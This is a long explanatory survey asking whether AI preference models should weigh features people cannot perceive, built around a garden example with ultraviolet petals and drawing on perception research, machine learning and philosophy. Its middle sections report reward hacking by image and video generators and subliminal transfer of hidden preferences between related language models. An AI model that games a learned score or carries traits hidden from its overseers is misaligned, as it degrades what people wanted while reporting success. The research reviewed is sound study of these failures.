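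Álvaro and colleagues compared colour-blind people with people who have normal colour vision, not the same people before and after a change in their vision, so the results do not prove that such a change would alter someone's preferences. Colour-blind people also grow up using colour names that suit the majority. The colour-blind participants tended to prefer colours they could name quickly and accurately, so yellow may appeal to them partly because they seldom mistake it for another colour. Ecological valence theory suggests that preferences may also differ because the two groups associate the same colours with different objects. A person who gained full colour vision as an adult might keep some of their old preferences, at least for a while.

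The Oz researchers hope to run an experiment that could show whether this happens. Ng told Science Friday that his group is trying to give colour-blind people full colour vision by stimulating some of their cones as if they were the missing type. The tests he describes include asking people to put the colours of the rainbow in order and checking whether a red apple stands out to them from a tree. If the researchers also asked people how much they liked each colour before and after, they could predict each person's new preferences from the old ones and check whether the prediction was right. The gene-therapy experiment on monkeys can't provide this evidence because it didn't test which colours the animals liked.

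Ng's group also wants to add a fourth type of signal for people with normal vision. That would be closer to seeing ultraviolet petals, but nobody knows whether the brain would turn the signal into a new colour. Live Science's *Scientists hijacked the human eye* reports that users currently have to fix their gaze and view the display in their peripheral vision. Even if the brain could use a fourth signal, looking at a tiny square for a few sessions would be very different from walking through a garden with the extra signal.

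### Music with frequencies too high to hear

In all these cases, people gained or lacked the ability to notice something, but a feature of recorded music could change what people like even though they never notice it.

In 2000, Tsutomu Oohashi and colleagues reported an experiment with Balinese gamelan music, which contains a lot of sound above the range of human hearing. Listeners did not hear these high frequencies when they were played alone, but rated the full music as more pleasant than the same music without them. Their brain activity also differed between the two versions.

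If the effect is real, a feature that people cannot consciously detect can affect their ratings. A preference model trained on comparisons of the two versions would learn a positive weight for the high frequencies, just as it would for a feature that people noticed and liked. It would correctly predict that people prefer the full version, even though they could not say why.

Later experiments cast doubt on this. Researchers at the Japanese broadcaster NHK found that listeners could not reliably tell music with very high frequencies from music without them. Kaoru Ashihara and Shogo Kiryu showed that when a loudspeaker plays high frequencies together with ordinary sound, distortion can create extra audible tones, and listeners may respond to those instead of the inaudible ones. Oohashi's team had used separate loudspeakers for the high frequencies to reduce this problem, so distortion does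 not obviously explain their result.

In 2016 Joshua Reiss combined the results of many experiments on high-resolution audio. Listeners distinguished it from standard-quality audio slightly more often than chance, and trained listeners did better. This makes it harder to dismiss every positive result, but it does little to support the claim about pleasure, because Reiss analysed whether people could hear a difference, not which version they liked. High-resolution recordings can also differ from standard ones in ways other than their highest frequencies, and someone who learns to hear the difference is no longer responding to something inaudible.

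Even if Oohashi and colleagues are right, the sound must have affected their listeners' bodies somehow. The faint regularity in the garden's leaf angles could affect visitors in the same way, but the ultraviolet markings could not have affected people who saw only the developers' photographs.

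## How learned preference models treat features people cannot see

The garden AI has the camera's ultraviolet readings, which the people whose choices it learned from did not, and it could use them in its scores. No published experiment seems to have trained a preference model on human ratings and then tested it on a feature outside the human senses. Researchers have studied whether AI systems use patterns that people overlook, what happens when developers push a learned score very high, and which of two features a model relies on when features that had always occurred together no longer do. Only the experiments on overlooked patterns involve features that people fail to notice. In the others, people could see or read the feature.

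### Patterns that people overlook

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that slight changes to the pixels of a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it, although people still saw the same object. Many researchers saw this as a flaw in the networks. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks were responding to real patterns that help predict what a photograph shows but people don't use. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

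Researchers tested this idea by deliberately mislabelling a collection of photographs. For example, they would adjust the pixels of a dog photograph until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on the collection did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could only have learned this from the slight patterns created by the pixel changes, so the same patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

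In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that these patterns are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images, which suggests that the patterns are less general than they seem. Some of what Ilyas and colleagues found may therefore reflect how classifiers learn more than what cats look like. But preference models, like classifiers, learn from examples that people have labelled, so they may well use such patterns. If they do, two photographs that look identical to people could get different scores even if both were taken with an ordinary camera.

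A language model can acquire another model's preferences from data in which people find no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiment, a "teacher" model was instructed to love cats and then asked to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded replies containing anything but numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before training. The researchers did not observe this effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore seem to carry patterns specific to the teacher that a closely related model can learn, rather than a general code for cats.

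The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. Like Cloud and colleagues, they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adjustment to them. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the numbers. One model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training at the best setting, this rose to 50% when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data, but only to 13% when the test had no instruction.

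Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of the training method. That conclusion may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them. The effect can also be very large. When the training data and the test both introduced the model as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers.

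This is more like the regularity in the garden's leaf angles than like ultraviolet, because anyone can read the numbers but nobody notices the pattern in them. If developers had one AI rate flower beds and trained a second AI on its ratings, the second might pick up quirks that no one could find by reading the ratings. However, these experiments used lists of numbers rather than ratings, and the two AIs would have to be related.

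### Slight changes that influence people

Patterns that networks use can also affect people's choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two almost identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People could look for as long as they liked, and the photograph might show something else. The researchers had adjusted the pixels in one version to push neural networks towards "cat" and in the other to push them towards "truck".

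People chose the networks' preferred version slightly more often than chance. Across three experiments, each with almost 400 people, they did so about 53% to 57% of the time. The rate rose with the size of the change, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. In one of the experiments, the second version carried a mirror image of the same pattern, so the amount of noise alone can't explain people's choices.

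An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks on such images was weak, and near chance once the researchers controlled for details of the design. It suggests that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' study, because both of their images came from the same photograph and so had nearly the same colours. Both studies found that the effect is small.

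The changes were slight, but attentive people can detect the larger ones, which they usually dismiss as noise. Participants also judged resemblance rather than liking. If liking worked the same way and people picked one version 55% of the time, a preference model would learn a score difference of 0.2 between two photographs that most people would call the same. That difference would match people's choices, even though they would probably deny having a preference.

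This blurs the boundary between perceived and unperceived features for anything the eye can detect. A visitor who cannot describe the regularity in the leaf angles might still be slightly more likely to choose the bed that has it. The ultraviolet markings remain unperceived because the eye cannot detect them.

### How a generator over-optimises a score

Small errors in a preference model matter more when developers use its score to train another system. Training can push the score so high that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. This is over-optimisation, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking and have studied closely in image generators.

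Suppose the garden AI's developers want a program that draws attractive flower beds. For each request, the program draws a group of pictures and the preference model scores them. A popular training method called GRPO then converts each score r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Then the program draws new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

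Dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial differences into strong signals. If four pictures score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best one has an advantage of 1.34. It has the same advantage if they score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, even though the preference model barely distinguishes the pictures. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a cause of over-optimisation, since differences that small may have nothing to do with what people like.

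The pictures also change as training goes on. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, point out that a preference model's scores are accurate only near the examples it learned from. Farther from those examples, it will overrate some pictures and underrate others. These errors don't cancel out, because training leads the generator to produce more pictures like the overrated ones and fewer like the underrated ones.

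Optimising a preference score does little harm at first, since a higher score usually means a better picture. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes the typical course. The score that the developers were optimising initially rose together with a second preference score not used in training, but the second score later levelled off or fell.

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing the new generator for moving too far from the original. Ye and colleagues explain that this often fails because the penalty compares the two generators on pictures made by the new one. Once those pictures become strange, the original generator has no relevant training either, so the comparison is unreliable. In one of their tests with a heavy penalty, the measured distance between the generators stayed stable while noisy textures spread through the videos. Their method keeps training the generator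 on real examples, or on examples from the original generator, while also training it to raise its score.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, 2026) add that developers often aim for the same high score whatever the request. A picture of a bare flower bed in winter may never score as high as one of roses in June, however well the program draws it. A program optimized to reach the same score for both could add roses nobody asked for.

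### Scores that rise while human judgment falls

Ye and colleagues tuned a video generator for 256 rounds and then asked people to compare its videos with the original generator's, without knowing which was which. With the older training methods, the learned score went up, but the tuned generator won only 4% to 8% of the comparisons and lost between 32% and 84%, with the rest tied. Its videos had become garish and over-stylised, or blurry and jittery. With Ye and colleagues' own method, the tuned generator won 32% and lost 16%.

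The scores did little to distinguish over-stylised videos from realistic ones. For a request to show water boiling in a glass kettle, the original video scored 1.18. One of the older methods produced an over-stylised video in which hardly anything moved, and it scored 1.80. The new method's realistic video scored 1.83.

The voters were fifteen researchers, who may dislike artificial-looking videos more than most people do. The older methods did much less damage when Ye and colleagues stopped training after 128 rounds and chose the settings carefully. In some cases they seem to have improved on the original, judging by how each fared against the new method.

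Image generators show similar problems. In *Pref-GRPO*, a generator's score on HPSv2, a widely used preference model, kept rising while its images became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) also reports lurid colours after training on a score from the same family of models. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports unrequested human figures and a drift towards anime. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes generators whose images all converge on one style or come out overexposed.

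Some of this evidence comes from other AI models' ratings. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with a larger generator, GPT-4o's rating for beauty rose from 0.55 to 0.65 after training, while its rating for realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. But when they trained a smaller generator on the same score, both ratings rose. Perhaps the smaller generator's images were initially so unrealistic that almost any training helped.

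Better preference models may be harder to exploit. In tests by Ba and colleagues, four scoring methods matched people's choice of the better of two images 60% to 88% of the time. The weakest was CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption and was not trained on preferences. Training an image generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its CLIP score by 7% but lowered its scores on two preference models by 3% and 4%. The gap between strong and weak scoring methods may be smaller elsewhere, because one of the two best methods and one of the two datasets used to test agreement came from an earlier paper by the same group.

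Optimising a learned score can also work as intended. *Z-Reward* (2026) tuned an image generator on its score. In another blind comparison, professional annotators favoured the tuned version's images over the untuned version's by a net 41.3%. Over-optimisation therefore depends on how far developers optimise a score and how good the score is, and human judges need to check the results along the way.

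### Are these images supernormal stimuli?

An over-saturated image resembles the thin red rod that gull chicks peck at more than a parent's bill, because both exaggerate a feature that attracted a response within its normal range. Here the preference model responds like the chick, while people prefer the original image. Laeng and colleagues suspected that people would stop choosing paintings with stronger colours once the colours looked unnatural. The tuned generators seem to have gone past that point, with the model's score still rising as people liked the images less.

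Peak shift is a partial parallel, since a preference model also learns from pairs in which people chose one option and rejected the other. But it does not explain the duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues found in their generators' images, because people do not like extra limbs. More likely, the preference models did not penalise extra limbs, so nothing stopped the generators from producing them.

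Faces come closer to a supernormal stimulus for people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Among the real faces, people ranked a face higher if they thought it more attractive, even when they were asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for aesthetic preference.

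Preference models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues used software to vary 40 attributes of a face one at a time and scored the results with five preference models. In four of them, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. They then asked an image generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the result with one of the models for 20 steps. The average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was supposed to reward images that matched the request, but its bias towards attractive faces outweighed the match.

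A network trained on human labels estimated the attractiveness of these faces. The optimised faces would be a supernormal stimulus for humans only if people preferred them to real ones, and nobody asked them. People might prefer the optimised faces, or might find them as unnatural as the over-saturated images.

In all these cases people could see the feature, and the preference model gave it too much weight. According to *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025), the preference model HPSv3 also scored deliberately unpretty professional photographs well below clean images, even when the request was for an unpretty style that the clean images ignored.

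Preference models may give weight to other features because they accompany what people like. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images with either of two common preference models turned the people in them, who were of various races, White. The raters could see race but may not have been judging it. White faces may have been more common in the images they rated highly.

Mannering and colleagues could correct the bias they found because they knew what to look for. They adjusted the scores to make them as independent of attractiveness as possible, which cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 for one generator. The garden AI's developers could do the same for ultraviolet, which the camera measures, but not for the leaf angles unless someone discovered the pattern.

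Over-optimisation may also have effects that nobody has noticed. A generator could raise its score with lurid colours, which human votes would reveal, but also with faint patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, which the votes would probably not reveal.

### When values and surface features come apart

A preference model that has learned why people choose something is more likely to extend their preferences sensibly. Suppose the garden's owner always picked flowers that were both yellow and good for bees. An AI that learned only to favor yellow would have no basis for judging ultraviolet markings, but one that learned to favor what is good for bees would have a reason to plant flowers whose markings help bees, even though the owner can't see those markings.

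In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn a user's moral values or surface preferences from the user's choices. They gave a model up to 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI assistants. In every example, the assistant the user chose had the same moral value and the same surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles and asked the model whether this user would prefer a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a justice-promoting one that writes formally.

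The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all of them scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

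The value and the surface feature predicted the user's choices equally well, so the examples could not show which one mattered, just as ratings can't separate the effect of visible markings from that of ultraviolet ones that always match them. The test measures which of the two a model tends to rely on when the examples support both equally, so the models were not wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, since surface features are easier to recognise and values don't always guide choices.

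In a simpler check, they also told people which value a user held and asked them to predict the user's choice. People got 91% right, and language models did well at a similar task. The models therefore seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices rather than applying it. The check doesn't show how often people would infer the value from the examples alone, which would be the most useful comparison.

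The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may show the opposite tendency. The tested models also learned from examples in a prompt, whereas developers train a preference model by changing its weights. The benchmark is about features that occur together, and everyone could read both of them. It is relevant to ultraviolet only because an AI that follows surface features is unlikely to find the reasons people might have to care about something they can't see.

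### Human-like similarity

How a model extends a preference depends partly on which things it treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked both people and a range of language models to judge the similarity between 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. The correlation between the human and model judgments is a measure of representational alignment, the degree to which a model and people represent the world in the same way.

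As a simplified example, suppose people rated stealing sweets 20 out of 100 for morality and helping a neighbour 90, and a program rates stealing a pen by averaging those two ratings, weighted by how similar it considers each act to stealing a pen. If it gives stealing sweets a weight of 90% and helping a neighbour 10%, it predicts 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27. If it treats the two as equally similar, it predicts 55 and might steal the pen.

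Wynn and colleagues gave a learning program each language model's similarities between actions in turn. The program learned people's moral ratings by trying 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs with more human-like similarities chose better actions in both stages, and fewer immoral ones. The similarities between new and familiar actions mattered more than those among the familiar ones. The results held for nine of ten values, including honesty and fairness. For the tenth, how difficult an action is, human-like similarities made no significant difference for unseen actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

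Human-like similarities don't help with everything. When the researchers rewarded the program for each description's character count, a length-based similarity measure worked better. The 50 actions also came from one dataset about justice, and the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

In the garden example, a fully human-like representation would treat petals with and without ultraviolet markings as the same, and so give them equal scores. The AI would then miss a difference the owner might care about, such as whether the flower attracts bees. The new actions in Wynn and colleagues' work were unfamiliar to the program, but people could judge how similar they were to the old ones, which they cannot do by looking at petals that differ only in ultraviolet markings.

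### What people see and models miss

Conversely, preference models for images can miss defects that people see. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one that people had marked as having visible defects, such as distorted objects. They then tested whether eight existing scoring methods rated the normal image higher. HPS did so in 108 pairs, little better than chance. Two others rated the defective image higher in most pairs. The most accurate, ImageReward, was right in about two thirds of pairs. A scoring method that the researchers tuned to detect such defects reached 80% accuracy, and adding it to the training of image generators made their images more realistic.

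A preference model can miss defects in images, much as people cannot see ultraviolet light. Its developers can discover these defects by asking people to look at the images. Similarly, the garden AI could tell its owner that a petal has ultraviolet markings, but the owner would still have to decide whether to care about them.

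## Philosophical arguments about whether preferences reach that far

An AI could tell the garden's owner that some petals carry ultraviolet markings, but the owner might have no preference about them. Preferences may stop at the limits of what people can perceive, imagine or understand. Philosophers have argued about all three limits, mostly using examples other than ultraviolet, such as forged paintings, the decision to have a child, and ants.

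### Paintings that look the same

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a copy so good that he could not tell them apart by looking, though he knew from other evidence which was the original. He argued that the two paintings can still differ aesthetically for him. Knowing that one is a copy gives him reason to think he could learn to see a difference, and makes looking at them now a kind of training. It also changes how he looks, because he searches for contrasts and has different comparisons in mind for each painting.

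His main evidence was the case of Han van Meegeren, a forger who passed off his own paintings as newly discovered Vermeers. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, by the philosopher Robert Hopkins, explains how the experts could have been fooled. Each time they judged a new fake, the "Vermeers" they compared it with included earlier fakes, so it seemed to fit. Once people knew which paintings were fakes and separated them from the real Vermeers, the difference became obvious even to amateurs.

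The garden's owner might learn to see the regularity in the leaf angles, as ophthalmologists learned to tell male from female retinas. But no training would let ordinary eyes see ultraviolet, so it raises a harder question that Goodman also asked, whether two things can differ aesthetically if nobody could ever tell them apart by looking.

Goodman replied that looking can never prove that two paintings are indistinguishable, since someone might notice a difference tomorrow. Hopkins finds this unconvincing. Goodman counted the hidden difference because viewers might learn to see it, so he has no reason to count it if they never can. By Goodman's own argument, the ultraviolet markings would make no aesthetic difference to people with ordinary eyes.

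Other philosophers reach that conclusion more directly. They hold that a feature matters aesthetically only if it affects someone's experience, and that it does so only if the person can tell things with it from things without it. Green (2007), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, thought most philosophers of art would say that a fake and an identical original usually don't differ aesthetically, although they may differ in other important ways.

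Hopkins accepts that aesthetic features must affect experience but denies that people must be able to detect them. He borrows Kendall Walton's example of a society that makes "guernicas" instead of paintings. These have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces stick out from the wall like relief maps. Picasso's flat canvas, which looks violent to us, might look cold and lifeless to people used to guernicas. What people know about an object can therefore change how it looks to them. Hopkins argues that such an experience reveals something about the object if the object really is the way the person sees it. He admits he has not proved that people can have all the experiences his account requires.

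On this view, an owner who knows that a petal has ultraviolet markings could rightly see it as a patterned petal. The AI would then have a preference to predict, but only for people who know about the markings. If the AI was what told them, it would have helped create the preference it was trying to predict.

It is easier to show that people's preferences extend to things they cannot see than to show that those preferences are aesthetic. Arielli (2024) observes in *Made by and for humans?* that people often value handmade objects above industrial ones and dislike factory goods that imitate handmade work. A buyer who discovers that a "handmade" vase came from a factory may want a refund, although the vase looks the same. But the buyer already cared about how things are made, whereas the garden's owner may have no similar reason to care about ultraviolet.

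Goodman's work on induction raises another difficulty. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Similarly, the owner's choices fit a liking for bold markings and a liking for bold visible markings equally well, but only the first would extend to ultraviolet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains that Goodman thought we favour "green" over "grue" out of habit, not because the two differ in principle. Habit helps less in the garden, because gardeners usually use "markings" to mean visible ones, while botanists also use it for ultraviolet ones.

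### Who counts as a suitable observer

According to response-dependent accounts, a thing is beautiful if it would please suitable observers in suitable conditions. This makes beauty depend on people without making every opinion correct, since someone might misjudge a garden in bad light or a bad mood. Whether an ultraviolet pattern can be beautiful then depends on who counts as a suitable observer.

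David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) suggests that better senses make better judges. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. If a finer tongue makes someone a better judge of wine, an eye that detects ultraviolet might make someone a better judge of petals. But the key proves only that the men detected something real, not that it made the wine worse. Ultraviolet vision would also be a new sense rather than a sharper version of one that everyone has, like the men's taste.

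Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989; reprinted 1999), proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, valuing something, for Lewis, means desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. Ideal conditions involve being fully acquainted with the thing in imagination.

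If "we" are people with ordinary eyes, the marked and unmarked beds look the same however carefully we imagine them, so the markings add nothing to the garden's beauty. They could still have instrumental value because of the bees. If "we" includes people with an ultraviolet receptor, the markings might be beautiful or garish. The answer could depend on the kind of receptor, and Lewis's definition does not specify which kind to imagine.

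Lewis argued elsewhere, in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), that people ordinarily learn what a new kind of experience is like by having it. An owner who has never seen ultraviolet as a colour therefore probably could not imagine it fully. To meet Lewis's ideal conditions, the owner would need eyes that can see ultraviolet as well as more thought.

Suppose the owner gained such eyes and loved the petals. One could say that the owner had discovered a beauty that was there all along, in which case an AI that had planted the flowers years earlier would have been right, though nobody could tell yet. Or one could say that the owner had acquired a new standard by which the petals are now beautiful, in which case the AI would have planted a garden for someone with different tastes. Lewis acknowledges a related difficulty with his own theory. It doesn't quite imply that different things would have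 been values if our dispositions had been different, but he thinks it comes "too close for comfort".

People with the same senses may also disagree. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) discusses what dispositional theories should say if we don't all respond alike. Colour-blind people's liking for yellow is a real example of such a difference. According to Nolan, Lewis allows that "we" may in the extreme case include only the speaker, so a marked bed could have value for one visitor but not for another.

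Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, describes suitable conditions differently, holding that an act is right if a person would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One possible principle is that it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can. By similar reasoning, anyone would have a reason to remove carbon monoxide from the glasshouse, whether or not they could smell it.

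But it would not settle the question of ultraviolet petals. Smith contrasts moral concern with love of a city, since a Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad isn't making a mistake. Taste in flowers seems more like love of a city. Two people with equally good eyes could reason perfectly and still disagree about whether they like the ultraviolet markings.

Some philosophers oppose any widening of the circle of observers. Hadravová (2025), in *De-humanize!*, discusses artworks that try to take people beyond the human point of view, such as a performance in which the audience imagine themselves as tunnelling moles. Drawing on Hume's remark about works with alien morals, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments", she argues that people should not seek to leave the human perspective even if art can draw them out of it. She also argues that ethical concern for other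 species does not depend on empathy with their point of view. The owner could therefore plant ultraviolet flowers for the bees' sake without trying to see them as a bee does. However, liking an ultraviolet petal involves no vice, so it falls outside Hume's moral objection, which was to works that present vice approvingly.

### Valuing an experience in advance

The AI could ask the owner whether seeing ultraviolet would be worthwhile, instead of asking which observers are suitable. L. A. Paul's argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014) implies that the owner could not rationally answer by imagining what it would be like. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person assigns each possible outcome a value and a probability, then picks the option with the highest expected value. For many personal choices, the value depends on what the outcome would be like to live through. If the experience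 is of a new kind, the person cannot know this beforehand and so cannot assign the outcome a value.

One of Paul's examples is having a first child. Parents learn something from the experience that they could not have learned in any other way, and it may also change what they care about. Someone who didn't want children might become a parent who cannot imagine life without them. Ultraviolet vision might similarly reveal a new colour and change how much a person likes familiar ones.

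Richard Pettigrew has given perhaps the strongest reply. People often don't know how good an outcome will be, and they can treat this like any other uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible values. Suppose a plain yellow bed is worth 1 to the owner, and seeing ultraviolet petals could be worth 5, 0.2 or −3. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected value is

0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.96

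The owner would then have reason to choose the ultraviolet petals over the yellow bed, without knowing what they look like. If the probabilities of 5 and −3 were swapped, the expected value would be −0.44 and the yellow bed would be better.

The reply works best when there is evidence for the probabilities. Prospective parents can ask thousands of people who already have children. Paul objects that other people's reports may not apply to the person choosing, and that someone who relies on them gives up deciding from their own point of view. No such reports exist for a new ultraviolet colour. The owner could only consider how people have reacted to other new perceptions, such as the laser-made colour olo, and those cases are few and quite different from one another. Pettigrew's method would still give an answer, but it would depend mostly on the guesses put into it.

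Paul suggests that people can instead choose a new experience to find out what it is like. An owner who enjoys discoveries might want ultraviolet vision for this reason, without knowing whether the petals will be beautiful. The AI could learn about this curiosity from the owner's other choices, but it still wouldn't know whether to plant the flowers for an owner with ordinary eyes.

Paul's argument limits what the owner can know, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to know. A scientist with a good enough model of the owner's brain might predict that the owner would love the petals after a particular change to the eye. This would be a fact about the owner, even if the owner couldn't confirm it beforehand. It is less clear whether the AI should act on this fact, especially if the owner never intends to have the change, because the garden would then suit a version of the owner who will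 never exist.

### Humans who serve ants

An AI far more intelligent than people might have options that people could not understand at all. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), points out that nobody can give a direct example, since it would have to be one that a person can think of. He therefore imagines humans aligned with ants, meaning that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story in seven fictional memoirs, each with a different form of alignment.

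In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, tasks that ants could, in a sense, understand. But the humans have never studied disease, so they carry on as usual and are not especially troubled when the ants start dying in large numbers.

The humans in the second memoir can act more freely, and they get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They therefore breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them, and the anteaters eat some of the ants. This resembles the over-optimisation of image generators, but developers could see from a lurid picture that something had gone wrong, whereas the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even after the fact.

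A fungus kills many of the ants in the next three memoirs, and each time a different restriction stops the humans from preventing the deaths. In the third, the humans study disease in their spare time and identify the fungus, but they continue to help only with the usual tasks. These tasks, such as building bridges, take less time as colonies collapse, so the humans can study more. In the fourth, they may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their knowledge only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but are not allowed to use an antifungal.

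There is little doubt about what the ants want in these cases. The fungus is to them what carbon monoxide is to visitors in the glasshouse. The restrictions cause the harm, because they prevent the humans from acting on an instrumental value they fully understand.

The sixth memoir removes most of the restrictions but makes the anthill sacred. The ants stay on Earth in unmodified hills, while humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants from new diseases and meteorites. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets too, even if that meant slightly different hills. The humans can't find out by watching ants in ordinary hills, and because the anthill is sacred, they can't try anything else.

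In the last memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop rapidly. The narrator is an engineer who builds the spaceships. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour, though its members disagree about how. It will next consider what ants would want in thought experiments from quantum physics.

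Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand spaceships would be different from the ants that exist. The Council might simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would reflect what humans think is good for ants more than what the ants want. The same objection would apply to a garden AI that found no human preference about ultraviolet and relied on its own idea of a good garden instead.

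Ultraviolet is a milder case than the spaceships, because the owner can understand what it is and lacks only the experience of seeing it. Conitzer imagines a similar case, in which an AI understands the physical world but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to Frank Jackson's imaginary colour scientist, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white environment and doesn't know what it is like to see red.

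With ultraviolet, both the AI and the owner could be in the scientist's position. The camera gives the AI readings, but perhaps neither has ever seen the colour. No member of a Council of such AIs would know what the petals look like to a creature that can see the markings. Biological enhancement, which Conitzer deliberately leaves out, might one day let a person see the new colour. That person's reaction could replace some of the guesswork, although it would come from someone whose senses had changed.

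The Council would have an easier task if there were facts about value that didn't depend on anyone's preferences. Conitzer notes that if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI might discover them without much guidance. If beauty were objective in the same way, an AI might discover that the ultraviolet petals are beautiful. Even then, people might not want that kind of beauty in their gardens.

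### Caring only about what one can comprehend

In the LessWrong post *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025) argues that human values don't extend as far as Conitzer's Council would have to look. Q Home claims that, by default, humans care only about things they could, in principle, easily comprehend or influence, because anything that was too hard to understand or change in the past could not have become part of their values. People can acquire new values, but only by building on old ones, so they come to care about something difficult because it resembles or is connected to something simpler.

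In one of Q Home's examples, people are most likely to care about diamonds as objects and about how they look, since both are easy to understand and affect. They are less likely to care about a diamond's atoms, and less still about the photons that bounce off it, which move too fast for people to deal with. They are least likely to care about quantum entanglement between the diamond's atoms and other objects. Similarly, someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* cares about Mario's position, not the current value of the game's random number generator.

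Q Home compares everything beyond the limit to noise. People may still want to predict the noise, because it could build up into a catastrophe by chance, but they don't care about its internal structure. The comparison fits carbon monoxide and the ants' fungus well.

In the early twentieth century, women who painted watch dials with radium shaped their brushes with their lips, not knowing that the paint could poison them. Avoiding radium had instrumental value for them, as clean air does for visitors to the glasshouse, but their case is not evidence that anyone cares about radiation for its own sake.

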